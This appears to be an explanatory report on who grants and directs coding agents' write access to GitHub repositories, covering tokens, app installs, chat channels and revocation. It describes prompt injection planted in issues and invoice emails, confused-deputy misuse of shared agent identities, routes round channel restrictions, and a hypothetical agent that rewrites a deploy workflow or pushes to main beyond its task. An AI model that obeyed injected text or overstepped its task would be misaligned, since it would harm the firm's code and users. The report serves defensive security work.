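# Security of coding agents that write to repositories from the web and the phone

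## What changes when a coding agent leaves the terminal

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, runs commands and edits files to complete a task. A developer can run one in the terminal, a window for typing commands, and follow what it does. By 2026 developers could also start one from a web browser, a phone, a chat channel or a comment on a bug report. The agent then fetches the project, changes it and sends the changes back without anyone opening a terminal. Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot, from the code-hosting site GitHub, can both work this way. Anyone who can make an agent write to a project can change the software people build from it, so it matters who has that power and what limits it.

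### Git and GitHub in brief

Programmers use Git to record a project's history and recover any earlier state. GitHub's *About Git* defines a repository as the whole collection of a project's files together with each file's revision history. A commit is a snapshot that a developer saves to that history. A branch is a parallel line of development, so a developer can work on one without disturbing the primary branch, usually called "main". Cloning a repository copies it, including its history, onto another machine, and pushing sends commits from that machine back to the copy on GitHub.

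A pull request is a proposal to merge commits from one branch into another. Colleagues can comment on it, approve it or ask for changes before merging. An issue is a discussion thread for a bug report, question or request, and GitHub lets anyone open one on a public repository. Write access is permission to push. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and anyone who obtains it can do whatever it permits.

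The last term is the workflow, an automated process that GitHub runs when something happens in the repository, such as a push or a new issue. Some workflows only run tests, while others deploy the software, which means they put the new version into service. Workflows are defined in files in the repository, so an agent that edits the project may be able to edit them too.

### An example firm

From here on, the example is an imaginary firm with two GitHub repositories. The public one, "Shop", holds the code for the firm's online store, and the private one, "Billing", holds the code that charges customers. A workflow in Billing deploys every push to the main branch to the live system.

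Ana is an administrator and can bypass the firm's branch rules, the conditions that GitHub enforces before a branch can change. Ben is a developer with write access to both repositories. Chloe is a customer who, like any member of the public, can open issues on "shop", but she has no access to "billing".

### Four ways to run the agent

| Arrangement | Whose machine runs the commands | Whose credential reaches the repository | Who is watching |
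|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the terminal | The developer's | The developer's existing login | The developer, or a second model |
| Cloud session | The provider's | One that the provider stores or mints | Perhaps nobody until the work is done |
| Remotely steered local session | The developer's | The developer's existing login | The developer, on a phone or in a browser |
| Agent that answers a mention | GitHub's or the provider's | Usually the agent's own account | Whoever reads the thread |

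Suppose Ben starts Claude Code from a terminal in his copy of "billing". The agent's commands run on his laptop, under his user account. When the agent pushes, Git uses a credential Ben already set up, perhaps a token that GitHub's command-line tool saved. GitHub treats the push as Ben's, and the agent needs no separate grant of access.

Even in the terminal, how closely Ben supervises the agent depends on a setting. In the mode that Anthropic calls Manual, Claude Code begins with read-only permissions and waits for Ben's approval before it edits a file or runs anything beyond a fixed set of harmless commands. The July 2026 version of GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot describes similar prompts in Copilot CLI, the terminal version of the agent. A command that Ben approves can write anywhere his account can, unless he has turned on a sandbox that confines it. Manual is also no longer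 the default in the terminal. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, terminal sessions start in Auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews the agent's actions in place of the person and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Copilot CLI also has an autopilot mode, and people who use it typically grant full permissions.

Now let Ben start the same task from his phone, on a train. Anthropic describes the phone app as a client "rather than a place where code runs". In a cloud session the work happens on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that by default runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. The sequence, as Anthropic sets it out, is short:

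1. Anthropic's system clones the repository to the virtual machine and runs a setup script if Ben has configured one.
2. It sets how much of the internet the session can reach.
3. The agent edits the code and runs tests.
4. The agent pushes a branch to GitHub for Ben to review.

Ben can put the phone away after submitting the task. The session runs until the agent finishes, then idles, and he can resume it later from another device.

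The virtual machine has none of Ben's logins, so he has to connect GitHub separately. He can sign in to GitHub through the browser, which lets a session clone any public repository but work in a private one only if the firm has installed the Claude GitHub App there (a GitHub App is a third-party service registered with GitHub that receives listed permissions on chosen repositories). Alternatively, he can run a command in his terminal that sends Anthropic the token his GitHub command-line tool uses. Anthropic stores the token encrypted, and cloud sessions that Ben starts himself can then reach every repository the token gives access to, without the app. If he later disconnects GitHub, Anthropic deletes its copy, but the token stays valid until he revokes it on GitHub.

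Cloud sessions have no Manual mode. Ben can choose Plan, where the agent proposes an approach and waits for his approval before editing. The other choices are Auto and a mode in which the agent edits files and pushes a branch without stopping. In those two modes, the main human check comes when he reads the changes afterwards. He can also have the agent manage a pull request. The session then receives GitHub's notices of failed tests and new review comments, and the agent pushes a fix whenever it finds a clear one. It may reply to reviewers from Ben's GitHub account, even while he is asleep, with a label showing that an agent wrote the reply. Anthropic warns that such a reply can trigger other automation that listens for comments, and advises customers to consider turning the feature off where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

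A remotely steered local session looks much the same on the phone but works differently. In Anthropic's version, Remote Control, Claude Code runs on Ben's laptop, which has to stay on, and he views and steers the session from his phone. The agent can still use Ben's files, tools and logins. The laptop polls Anthropic's servers for work over outgoing connections and opens no port to the internet. Those servers pass messages between the phone and the laptop and keep a transcript. No virtual machine separates the agent from the rest of Ben's files, and it runs in a sandbox only if he turns one on.

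Manual mode is available here, and its prompts stay open until Ben answers them, but a person approving commands on a small screen between stations probably reads them less carefully. The new weakness is his Claude account, because anyone who can sign in as Ben may be able to steer a program on his laptop. Anthropic's Trusted Devices setting guards against this by requiring an enrolled device and, within the past 18 hours, either a sign-in or a fingerprint, face or passkey check. As of November 2026 it was in beta and off by default, and turning it on for an organisation did not protect sessions already running. Anthropic also prevents a repository's settings file from turning on automatic connection to Remote Control for people who open the project, though the file can turn it off.

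In the remaining arrangement, Ben starts the agent by typing "@claude fix this" in a comment under an issue on "shop". The comment triggers a workflow that runs the agent, by default on one of GitHub's servers. The agent acts as the Claude GitHub App, not as Ben. Someone with administrator access to the repository, here Ana, must have set this up beforehand. According to Anthropic, the run fails by default if the person who triggered it lacks write access, so the same comment from Chloe would not start the agent. Runs triggered by bots also fail by default, which prevents bots from triggering the agent in a loop. GitHub's own hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, also responds only to people with write access. It works in a temporary environment that GitHub destroys afterwards, and it can push to only one branch of one repository.

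When an agent takes tasks through workplace chat, its access to the repository depends less on who is asking. Claude Tag puts the agent into Slack channels under one shared identity, whose access an administrator configures. By default, anyone in a channel can give it a task. The older integration, Claude Code in Slack, ran each session under an individual's account, and Anthropic still directs Pro and Max customers to it.

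### From a borrowed login to a stored one

In the terminal, a coding agent uses a login that already exists on one machine. Outside the terminal, a provider stores a credential or creates a new one, several people may be able to use it, and the agent keeps working with nobody present. Remote Control is a partial exception because the login stays on the laptop, but instructions arrive from outside it.

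Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for moving away from agents that act as their user. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. A shared channel also has no obvious owner, so when three engineers and a product manager are debugging together and all instruct the agent, it is unclear whose permissions should apply. Rather than using any user's permissions, the agent gets its own accounts, and the administrator decides what it can do in each channel.

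The agent uses no personal credentials in the channel, so a colleague can't use it to get at Ben's private documents. An administrator can also cut off the agent everywhere by revoking one identity. The drawback is that a person's own access no longer limits what they can obtain through the agent. If Ana lets the agent read "billing" from the firm's payments channel, a designer in that channel who has no access to the repository can ask the agent what is in it. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the arrangement unusual but necessary. In the same post, it lists among its future plans a check for organisations with complex clearance structures, which would require both the channel's permissions and the requester's own. Anthropic thus seems to accept that the channel is too coarse a boundary for some customers.

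Leaving the terminal also removes some dangers. An agent in Ben's terminal may be able to read his other projects and his saved keys. A cloud session's machine holds little of his besides a clone of the repository, and by default it can reach only an approved list of internet addresses. Copilot cloud agent is limited to a single branch, so it can do much less to the firm's code than Ben can. The risk to the developer's computer therefore falls, but the repository stays exposed, and for "billing" the repository is the more valuable target.

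### Three sources of harm

Chloe can't start the agent, but it can still read what she writes. Suppose she opens an issue on "shop" about a broken checkout page and includes a sentence asking any agent that reads it to make some extra change to the code. Ben skims the issue and mentions the agent in a comment below it. The check on the requester passes because Ben has write access, and the agent reads Chloe's sentence along with everything else. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will treat it as an instruction. GitHub says its Copilot cloud agent filters out hidden characters that could conceal such a sentence from human readers, but this doesn't help if the sentence is visible and Ben didn't read that far.

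An insider or an account thief doesn't need such tricks, because they can simply tell the agent what to do. The insider might be the designer in the payments channel, or Ben himself, using the agent's account for a change he would rather not make under his own name. A thief who takes over Ben's Claude account needs neither his laptop nor his GitHub password, because Anthropic lets account holders send messages into a running cloud session from any machine where they are logged in. Trusted Devices might not help, since Anthropic says it covers Remote Control and a computer-access feature in another product, and does not mention cloud sessions.

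The third source is an agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved. Ana asks for a fix to a rounding error in "billing", and the agent also rewrites the deployment workflow because a test failed, or pushes straight to main. If the session runs on Ana's own credential, the branch rules that would stop Ben may not stop the agent. GitHub warns that Copilot CLI may propose commands that delete files or format a drive, and it holds the user responsible for the commands that Copilot CLI executes. That makes some sense when a person has read and approved the command, but it is harder to apply to a cloud session running overnight, when the only reviewer of each step may be another model.

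## How an agent is granted access to repositories, and by whom

Before a cloud session can clone Billing, somebody has to give the agent's provider a credential with access to it. On GitHub this is usually done in one of four ways. Ben can sign in to GitHub from the provider's website, Ana can install the provider's GitHub App on the firm's account, Ben can hand over the token that his command-line tool already uses, or the firm can switch on an agent that GitHub runs itself. Most providers combine the sign-in with the app. Who has to consent depends on the method, and Ben can give an outside service access to Billing by handing over his token, without Ana taking any part.

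### Authorising an app and installing it

GitHub asks for two kinds of consent on similar-looking screens. Authorising an app lets it act on the user's behalf. Installing an app gives it listed permissions, such as reading and writing code, on repositories the installer picks. A user can do either without the other. Signing in with GitHub on a provider's website is an authorisation, and each developer must do it personally before the app can act for them.

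An app that acts for a user can access private repositories only in accounts that have installed it. If Ben signs in to Claude with GitHub and nobody at the firm has installed the Claude GitHub App, Anthropic learns who he is on GitHub but can't open Billing. If Ana has installed the app and Ben has never signed in, the app can work in Billing under its own name but not under his.

The firm's two repositories belong to a GitHub organisation, a shared account with one or more owners. Ana is an owner, so she can install apps there. By default, a repository's administrator can also install an app on that repository, unless the app requests organisation permissions or the right to administer repositories. Ben has only write access, so if he tries to install the app, GitHub sends the owners a request instead.

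Ana then chooses whether to give the app access to all repositories or only selected ones. In *GitHub repositories and permissions*, Mistral, whose Vibe Code Web is another cloud coding agent, recommends the narrowest choice that suits the work. It recommends "all repositories" only for customers who trust the integration across the whole account and want it to get access to new repositories automatically. Whichever Ana chooses, the app also gets access to any repository it creates. Every GitHub App can also read public repositories, so Ana can't use the installation to keep an agent from reading Shop.

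If the provider later wants more permissions, it has to ask again. Anthropic's *GitHub Enterprise Server* describes how this works for firms that run GitHub on their own servers and register their own copy of the app. GitHub asks an owner of each installation to approve the new permissions, and the old ones apply until an owner does.

### User access tokens and installation access tokens

Once Ben has authorised an app, the provider can obtain a user access token, a credential that lets it act as him. The provider's site sends his browser to GitHub, Ben approves, and GitHub sends the browser back with a short code. The provider exchanges that code and its own secret for the token. According to GitHub, the token expires after 8 hours by default, but it comes with a refresh token that the provider can use for six months to get replacements. A provider can also turn off expiry for its app.

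The token carries only the rights that the user and the app both have, a rule Mistral summarizes as "The narrower of the two wins." In GitHub's example, the app has access to repositories A and B and the user has access to B and C, so the token can access only B. Permissions work the same way. If the app can write code and the user can only read it, the token can only read.

Suppose Ana has installed an app on Shop and Billing, and Ben also keeps a private repository called Notes on his personal GitHub account. A user access token for Ben gives access to Shop and Billing but not Notes, because nobody has installed the app there. Chloe, the customer, can authorise the same app, but her token won't give access to Billing because she has no access to it. Ana can administer the repositories, but a token that GitHub issues to the app on her behalf can't if the app lacks that permission. The provider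 can limit a token further by naming a single repository when requesting the token.

An installation access token lets the app act as itself, with no user involved. To get one, the provider proves to GitHub that it controls the app, using a signed message called a JSON web token, and names an installation, such as the one on the firm's account. The token expires after one hour. By default, it covers every repository in the installation, with every permission that the app has. The provider can limit it to as many as 500 named repositories and a smaller set of permissions, but can't exceed what the owner granted.

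An installation access token doesn't depend on any user's rights, so GitHub can't use it to tell Ben's request from Chloe's. If the provider let Chloe direct the agent, the agent could open Billing for her just as it could for Ben. GitHub checks the person's own access when the agent uses a user access token, but the provider has to make that check when the agent uses an installation access token.

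Mistral uses both kinds of token. Vibe Code Web clones, commits, pushes and opens pull requests with the user's token, and the app uses an installation access token for actions it takes as itself. Because the agent pushes with the user's token, its pushes fail if the user authorised the app without having write permission on the repository. Mistral lists this among its common problems, but it is the intended result of the narrower-wins rule.

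In a Slack channel, Claude Tag does not consider the requester's own access. Anthropic's *Configure GitHub* describes a stricter rule for one-to-one messages about a repository on a firm's own GitHub server. Claude adds the repository only if the sender's GitHub account can push to it and the app's installation includes it. If Ana's firm ran such a server, the designer could have the agent read Billing through the payments channel but not through a private message.

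### Handing over a command-line token

Many developers use `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, which keeps a login token on their machine. When Ben logs in through the browser, GitHub issues an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets one service act for a user on another. Broad categories called scopes limit what the token can do, but they don't restrict it to chosen repositories.

GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines `repo`, the scope that matters here, as full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code. It also covers collaborators, deployment statuses, webhooks (the automatic messages GitHub sends to other services when something happens in a repository) and some organisation resources, such as team memberships. The token carries most of Ben's existing rights but can't add to them.

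Ben can't narrow this access much either, because `repo` is one of three scopes that a user cannot remove from the tool's login, according to GitHub's *gh auth refresh*. He could instead log in with a fine-grained personal access token, which he would create by hand for chosen repositories, but GitHub warns in *gh auth login* that this can make the tool confusing to use.

Claude Code's `/web-setup` command, which sends this token to Anthropic, asks only for a single confirmation from Ben. If he has already connected GitHub in the browser, the command warns him that the token will replace that connection for his cloud sessions. It also warns him if the token lacks the separate `workflow` scope, because GitHub can then reject pushes that change workflow files. Anthropic explains how to add the scope, but Ben might do better to leave it off, because a workflow deploys Billing to the live system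 and few of the tasks he would start from a phone need to change that workflow.

Ana should be even more careful, because her token has administrator access, and the `repo` scope lets its holder manage webhooks and collaborators as well as code. The agent may never be able to use those permissions, since Anthropic keeps the token off the session's machine, but Anthropic's servers still hold a token that has them.

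### How Claude Code's rule changed during 2026

Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* said in May 2026, and still said on 20 September, that a cloud session could reach any repository the connecting GitHub account could see. This applied to both ways of connecting GitHub, whether or not the Claude GitHub App was installed on the repository. The app enabled the notices that let the agent respond to failed tests and review comments, but installing it was, in Anthropic's words, "not a session-level access control".

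By 23 November, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud* had replaced this with the rule described earlier, under which browser connections need the app for private repositories but `/web-setup` tokens don't.

Suppose Ana also still has access to Archive, a private repository at a former employer that never removed her. The employer has not installed the Claude app, and neither has Ben for Notes.

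| Connection and date | Ana's sessions can reach | Ben's sessions can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Browser or `/web-setup`, May to September 2026 | Shop, Billing, Archive | Shop, Billing, Notes |
| Browser, November 2026, firm has not installed the app | Shop, for cloning | Shop, for cloning |
| Browser, November 2026, firm has installed the app on both repositories | Shop, Billing | Shop, Billing |
| `/web-setup`, November 2026, with or without the app | Shop, Billing, Archive | Shop, Billing, Notes |

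Under the old rule, Ana's decision about the app didn't affect which code the agent could reach. Anthropic advised firms to restrict access on GitHub, for example by limiting who belonged to a team. That works, but to keep the agent out of Billing, Ana would have had to remove Ben's access too, even though he works on it. The former employer was worse off, because it had no relationship with Anthropic and no reason to suspect that Ana's account could give an agent access to its code.

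The old rule also fits badly with GitHub's description of user access tokens, which can't access private repositories in accounts that haven't installed the app. Either Anthropic was using a broader credential for browser connections, such as a traditional OAuth token, or its documentation overstated what those sessions could reach. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. The November rule matches GitHub's. If browser connections now use a user access token, Ben could read Shop without the app, but the app would have to be installed there before his agent could push to it.

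The `/web-setup` exception applies to sessions that a person starts. In a Claude project, where the agent coordinates several sessions on one body of work, each repository that a session clones must have the app installed, however the user connected GitHub.

Ben can also send code to a cloud session by running `claude --cloud` on his laptop in a copy of a GitHub repository that doesn't have the app. Claude Code then bundles the local copy and uploads it to Anthropic. The bundle normally includes the history of every branch and Ben's uncommitted changes to tracked files. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest passwords or keys, but on native Windows it uploads them. The bundle must be under 100 MB, so Claude Code sends less of the history if the repository is too large. The session can push its work back only if Ben's GitHub connection has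 push access. If Ana declines to install the app, she limits what the agent can change in Billing through a browser connection, but Ben can still send Billing's code to Anthropic because he already has a copy.

### An agent built into the code host

Copilot cloud agent needs neither an outside app nor a token from Ben, because GitHub already holds the code. Instead, the people who run the firm's GitHub account grant access. GitHub's guidance for enterprises, which are accounts that group several organisations, describes two layers of policy. The enterprise owner sets a baseline for the agent, and each organisation's owners can restrict it further. Together they decide which organisations and repositories the agent will work in, and they withdraw access by changing the same settings.

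GitHub gives each workflow a temporary credential called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and an enterprise can set the token's default permissions. Lowering that default to read-only doesn't remove Copilot's write access, because, according to GitHub, the policy doesn't affect the token that Copilot receives for its sessions. The policy applies to the steps that prepare the agent's environment, and developers can set their own permissions in the file that defines those steps.

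### What an organisation can switch off

On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, a firm has its own Claude organisation, separate from its GitHub organisation, with Owners who control the settings. Members can't sign in with GitHub for cloud sessions until an Owner turns on the GitHub connector. A second setting, Quick setup, is off by default. Anthropic presents it as a way to shorten members' setup, since it skips the prompt to install the GitHub App and creates a working environment for them. It also makes `/web-setup` available, which lets every member send Anthropic their own GitHub token. Because Quick setup skips the prompt, members are also less likely to install the GitHub App, which gives narrower access.

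In firms that assign custom roles, members can start sessions on Anthropic's infrastructure only if their role includes the cloud sessions permission. An Owner can also turn off cloud sessions, which is the setting that would stop Ben from uploading his copy of Billing through the firm's plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's Zero Data Retention, its configuration for American health-privacy law or their own encryption keys can't use cloud sessions.

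These switches apply to the firm's Claude organisation, but Ben may also pay for a personal Claude plan. Anthropic documents the Quick setup switch only for Team and Enterprise, so he could run `/web-setup` on a personal plan whatever the firm's setting. Connecting through the browser from that plan would still require the app on Billing, but if Ana had already installed it for the firm, that installation would appear to satisfy GitHub's rule. The installation belongs to the firm's GitHub account, and neither GitHub's rule nor Anthropic's includes a condition about the user's Claude plan. Ana would need a workplace policy on personal plans as well as these settings.

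The person who completes the link between the firm's GitHub organisation and Claude Tag must be both an owner on GitHub and an Owner in the Claude organisation. An administrator then chooses repositories for Slack as a whole, for a workspace or for a single channel. Someone who manages only a channel can add repositories to it if their GitHub account administers them. Choosing every repository in an account also covers those the firm creates later, and Anthropic asks for a separate confirmation.

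On GitHub, an organisation owner can restrict app installation to owners, which also stops repository administrators from adding their repositories to an existing installation. They can still send requests to an owner, unless the owner blocks those too. Traditional OAuth apps need the organisation's approval by default, but an owner can't approve one for some repositories and refuse it for others.

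If an organisation requires single sign-on, where staff log in through the firm's own identity system, each user must separately authorise the Claude app for that organisation, according to Anthropic. Until they do, GitHub leaves the organisation's private repositories out of the user's list, even though the connection otherwise works. Some large firms create and control their employees' GitHub accounts. These firms must approve the Claude app for the whole enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Using the GitHub integration*.

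### What stays valid after a disconnection

Suppose Ben is leaving and wants to remove all of the agent's access. If he disconnects GitHub in his Claude settings, a token he sent with `/web-setup` stays valid until he revokes it on GitHub. If he logged in to `gh` through the browser, GitHub lists the token under "GitHub CLI" rather than Claude, so he might easily overlook it. Revoking that entry also logs `gh` out on his computers.

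Ben's authorisation of the Claude GitHub App is a separate entry. GitHub lets only the person who authorised an app revoke that authorisation, so Ana can't do it for him. She can suspend or uninstall the app, which blocks it from the firm's repositories but also stops it working for everyone else there. According to GitHub, suspending the app leaves members' authorisations in place, and after an uninstallation the app may still act for Ben in other accounts that have it installed.

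| Step | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect GitHub in Claude | Ben | His cloud sessions' access to GitHub | The `/web-setup` token, which stays valid on GitHub |
| Revoke the "GitHub CLI" entry on GitHub | Ben | The `/web-setup` token and his `gh` logins | The Claude app's authorisation and installation |
| Revoke the Claude app's authorisation on GitHub | Ben only | The app acting as Ben in any account | The app acting as itself where the firm installed it |
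| Suspend or uninstall the Claude app | Ana, as an owner | The app's access to the firm's repositories | Ben's authorisation, and any `/web-setup` token |
| End Ben's access to Billing on GitHub | Ana | Every token of Ben's, for Billing | The app acting as itself |

When an employee leaves, the last step is the most effective, because a user's token can never do more than the user can. That step also covers any token Ana doesn't know about. If Ben's agent had been pushing through a shared identity such as Claude Tag's, she would also have to change the channel's repositories or membership.

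Revoking access does not undo work the agent has already done. Mistral notes that revocation stops new sessions from reaching the repositories, but existing branches, commits and pull requests stay on GitHub. A session that had already cloned the Billing repository would presumably keep its copy until the provider deleted the machine.

### Agents from other providers

OpenAI's Codex cloud and Cursor, a code editor with its own cloud agents, also work through GitHub Apps. *Connecting GitHub to OpenAI Codex*, a customer guide from the e-commerce software company Noibu, describes two steps for connecting Codex. The developer first authorises Codex, which lets it see their GitHub profile but no code. An administrator then approves the app and chooses which repositories it can access. In *Connect a Personal GitHub Account and Multiple Organizations to ChatGPT, Codex*, a user on OpenAI's forum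 found that each personal account or organisation needed its own installation, which is how GitHub Apps generally work.

Unlike Mistral's agent, Codex uses a short-lived installation access token for each operation, with the fewest permissions the task needs. It also respects the user's own GitHub permissions. GitHub would not enforce those on an installation access token, so OpenAI presumably checks them itself. If so, the result for Ben should match the narrower-wins rule, but that depends on OpenAI's check being correct.

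Cursor's arrangement can confuse its users. In a thread on its forum, *Integrations tab github organization*, someone asked about an unfamiliar name in the list of connected organisations. The reply said that the list shows the owners of repositories the app was given access to during setup, including personal accounts, and that the user could suspend or uninstall the app on GitHub. In *Multi-Account Issue + Stale Account in Github Intergration*, another user reported that an old GitHub account stayed connected after they had disconnected and reinstalled the app, and that they couldn't remove it because they could no longer log in to it. This is a single unconfirmed report, but such a case would be hard to fix because GitHub lets only the person who granted an authorisation revoke it.

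The table compares these agents with those already described. `/web-setup` is the only way the provider can gain write access to a private repository without the agreement of anyone who administers it on GitHub.

| Agent | Whose consent it needs | What the agent can reach | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud session, browser sign-in | The developer's, and for private repositories that of an owner or repository administrator who installs the app | Public repositories, and private ones that the installation covers | The developer disconnects in Claude and revokes on GitHub, or an owner uninstalls the app |
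| Claude Code cloud session, `/web-setup` | The developer's, and on Team and Enterprise plans an Owner's, through Quick setup | Everything the developer's `gh` token reaches | The developer disconnects in Claude, then revokes the token on GitHub |
| Copilot cloud agent | That of the enterprise's and organisation's owners | Repositories where they enable it, one per task | The owners change the policy |
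| Codex cloud | The developer's, and an administrator's for the app | Repositories that the administrator picks, within the developer's own rights | An owner changes or uninstalls the app on GitHub |
| Cursor | That of whoever installs the app on the account | Repositories that the app receives at setup | The account's owner suspends or uninstalls the app on GitHub |
| Mistral Vibe Code Web | The developer's, and an owner's where the organisation requires approval | The narrower of the developer's and the app's rights | The developer revokes the authorisation, or an owner changes the installation |

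## Who can direct an agent that already has access

The people who give an agent access to a repository are often not the people who use it. Ana might install the Claude GitHub App on the Billing repository, and months later a dozen colleagues, a nightly schedule and review comments could all be triggering the agent there. Claude Tag separates the roles further. According to Anthropic, installing the app in Slack gives it no GitHub credentials, because an Owner of the firm's Claude organisation provides those separately. Neither the installer nor the Owner has to instruct the agent, and most of the people who do instruct it have not granted it any access.

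Once the agent has access, Billing's safety depends on what stops unauthorized people from directing the agent. That may be a password, a GitHub permission, membership of a chat channel, or little more than the model's own judgement.

### The confused deputy

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use rights that they lack. The name comes from a 1988 paper by N. Hardy, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites in its work on the same failure in agent frameworks. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the classic case, in which a compiler had permission to write statistics into a protected directory that also held a billing file. A user with no right to change that file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

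The paper defines the failure by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy holds it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. All four hold when the designer in the payments channel asks Claude Tag what is in Billing, a repository that the agent can open but she can't.

Whether that is a fault is debatable. Under the definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), it is a fault because an agent should act with the user's permissions, not its own higher ones. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary and gets the list because the agent can read the personnel database. Anthropic's position is that an administrator chose to give the channel this access, so the designer's right to use it comes from being in the channel. That defence is fair if Ana knew who was in the channel, but it weakens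 each time somebody joins.

Chloe's issue is a harder case. Ben starts the agent and may have every right to do what it does, so comparing his rights with the agent's reveals no problem. But if a sentence in her issue changes what the agent does, the agent is using Ben's rights for Chloe. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents differ from the older programs partly because the hostile request arrives inside a document or message rather than as an explicit command. An agent's decisions also depend on its prompt and can vary from run to run, and the authority behind an action may pass through several people, services and other agents.

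In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment tool carries it out because the credential is valid. GitHub has much the same problem when a coding agent pushes. The token is valid but doesn't record whose instruction led to the push.

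Language models are easy to use this way because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of the person prompting them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Cutting the agent's permissions limits the damage, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that tight limits can also stop an agent from finishing tasks that need different tools at different points. The same paper describes checking each action against a policy as the agent works as a more promising approach. However, somebody has to write a policy for each kind of task, and researchers have tried the approach on relatively few coding workflows.

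### The provider's website, app and command line

Ben's own cloud sessions have the simplest check. He signs in to his Claude account, subject to any role restrictions his firm has set, and GitHub then applies its rules to the connection he made. Nobody else has to agree, and the check is the same on his phone as at his desk.

The phone gives him nearly full control. He can change the permission mode of a running session, so anyone holding his signed-in phone could switch a session from Plan, where it waits for his approval, to Auto. Bypass permissions, which skips the approval checks, is the only mode that Anthropic keeps out of the app for both cloud and Remote Control sessions.

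Ben can also send a follow-up from any computer where he has logged in, using a command that needs only the session's ID or link. The command also works for sessions on his firm's own servers. Anthropic suggests it for automated scripts as well as for people. A script would need Ben's login to send the message, so anyone who can edit the script may be able to send his agent instructions that would appear to come from Ben.

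A firm can also share access through a cloud environment, and this is easier to miss. Each cloud session runs in an environment, a saved configuration that sets its network access and may include network secrets. These are keys for other services, which Anthropic's proxy adds to the agent's requests. An Owner can share an environment with the whole firm, and Anthropic applies the environment's secrets to every session that runs there, whoever started it. Suppose the firm shares an environment holding the key to its payment provider, so that Ben can test Billing. Any colleague who can start cloud sessions could then have the agent call the payment provider, without seeing the key or having access to Billing.

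### Mentions and assignments on GitHub

Besides letting only people with write access trigger Copilot cloud agent, GitHub withholds everyone else's comments from it, according to its June 2026 documentation.

Chloe can open an issue on Shop and mention the agent in a comment under it, but the agent won't start. If she comments on an issue that Ben wrote, the agent works on Ben's issue without seeing her comment. Only people who can already push to the repository can start Copilot, so nobody can use it to reach code they couldn't otherwise access, the way the designer did in Slack.

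If Ben assigns Chloe's issue to the agent, GitHub accepts the assignment because he has write access. The rule about comments doesn't help, because Chloe's words are in the issue itself. GitHub also filters out hidden characters and HTML comments, which don't appear on the page, but the filter presumably leaves any text that Ben could have read. GitHub has checked Ben's access, but the agent's instructions are almost entirely Chloe's text.

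Ben could open a new issue and describe the fault in his own words, but he would lose any detail he forgot to copy. The Claude workflow on GitHub makes a similar check and has the same gap.

### A chat channel with one shared identity

Claude Tag relies mostly on Slack to control who can direct it, and by default it takes tasks from anyone in the channel. Anthropic writes in its December 2026 documentation, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." According to Anthropic, Claude may also answer messages that don't mention it, and it follows replies in threads where it is already working.

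Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* gives the example of a colleague who adds a request to someone else's thread without mentioning Claude, and the agent includes it in the work under way. In the payments channel, Ben could ask for a change to Billing and the designer could redirect the work with one reply. Deleting the reply wouldn't undo it, because Claude would already have received the message, so she would have to post a correction.

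In *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, Anthropic explains that administrators set a baseline of access for a workspace, which every channel inherits unless they override it. They do this by attaching a bundle, which is a set of credentials, repositories and tools. The security company Tenable examined this arrangement and reported it to Anthropic on 30 June 2026, a week after the product's release. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) contrasts it with Slack's own GitHub integration, which works through each person's GitHub login. For services such as Google Drive, the bundle can reuse the login of the administrator who connected the service.

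Tenable compares a channel's shared access with older shared identities such as deploy bots, and notes that it also limits people, because nobody can bring their own privileges into the channel. The main risk is a public channel, and Tenable quotes Anthropic's warning that a bundle attached to one gives its access to anyone who joins. A Slack user who can add people to the payments channel can therefore give them access to Billing, perhaps without knowing it.

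Inherited access can extend beyond channels to direct messages. A one-to-one message to Claude normally runs on the sender's own Claude account. But by default, a full Slack member who hasn't connected an account can message Claude for up to seven days at the firm's expense, within a spending limit. In those conversations, Claude can reach whatever it could reach in a new channel created by that member. If Ana attaches Billing to the whole workspace, she gives everyone in the workspace access to it, so a private channel is a better place for it.

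An Owner can restrict who may use Claude. On the Team plan, one switch limits it to people with a connected account in the firm's Claude organisation, though it doesn't always do so in channels shared with other companies. On Enterprise, the switch limits it by role, with some surprises:

- Every built-in role allows Claude Tag, so the switch excludes only people whose custom role doesn't.
- Anyone who belongs to several groups keeps access if one of their roles allows it.
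- The switch covers messages that people send. Claude can still reply to a post from an app, bot or Slack workflow that mentions it, so a designer without permission might get round the restriction by building a workflow that posts for her.

When someone else started the thread, Claude still receives replies from an excluded person, marked as coming from a person who can't use it. Anthropic says that Claude reads them as context and doesn't act on them. This safeguard presumably depends in part on the model respecting the mark, so it is weaker than a refusal by GitHub. Pluto Security, which sells protection for such tools, says of Claude Tag that instructions in the prompt are not an enforced barrier. Ana shouldn't rely on a channel instruction such as "only take orders about Billing from developers".

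The rules are stricter for Slack guests, who are people from outside the firm admitted to particular channels. By default, Claude doesn't answer in a channel that includes a guest. An administrator can instead choose "Channel only", which removes access inherited from the workspace while a guest is present. A repository attached directly to the payments channel stays available, and a guest can have Claude use it, so the setting's name may mislead Ana. Guests can't approve Claude's requests for permission. Channels shared with another company follow similar rules.

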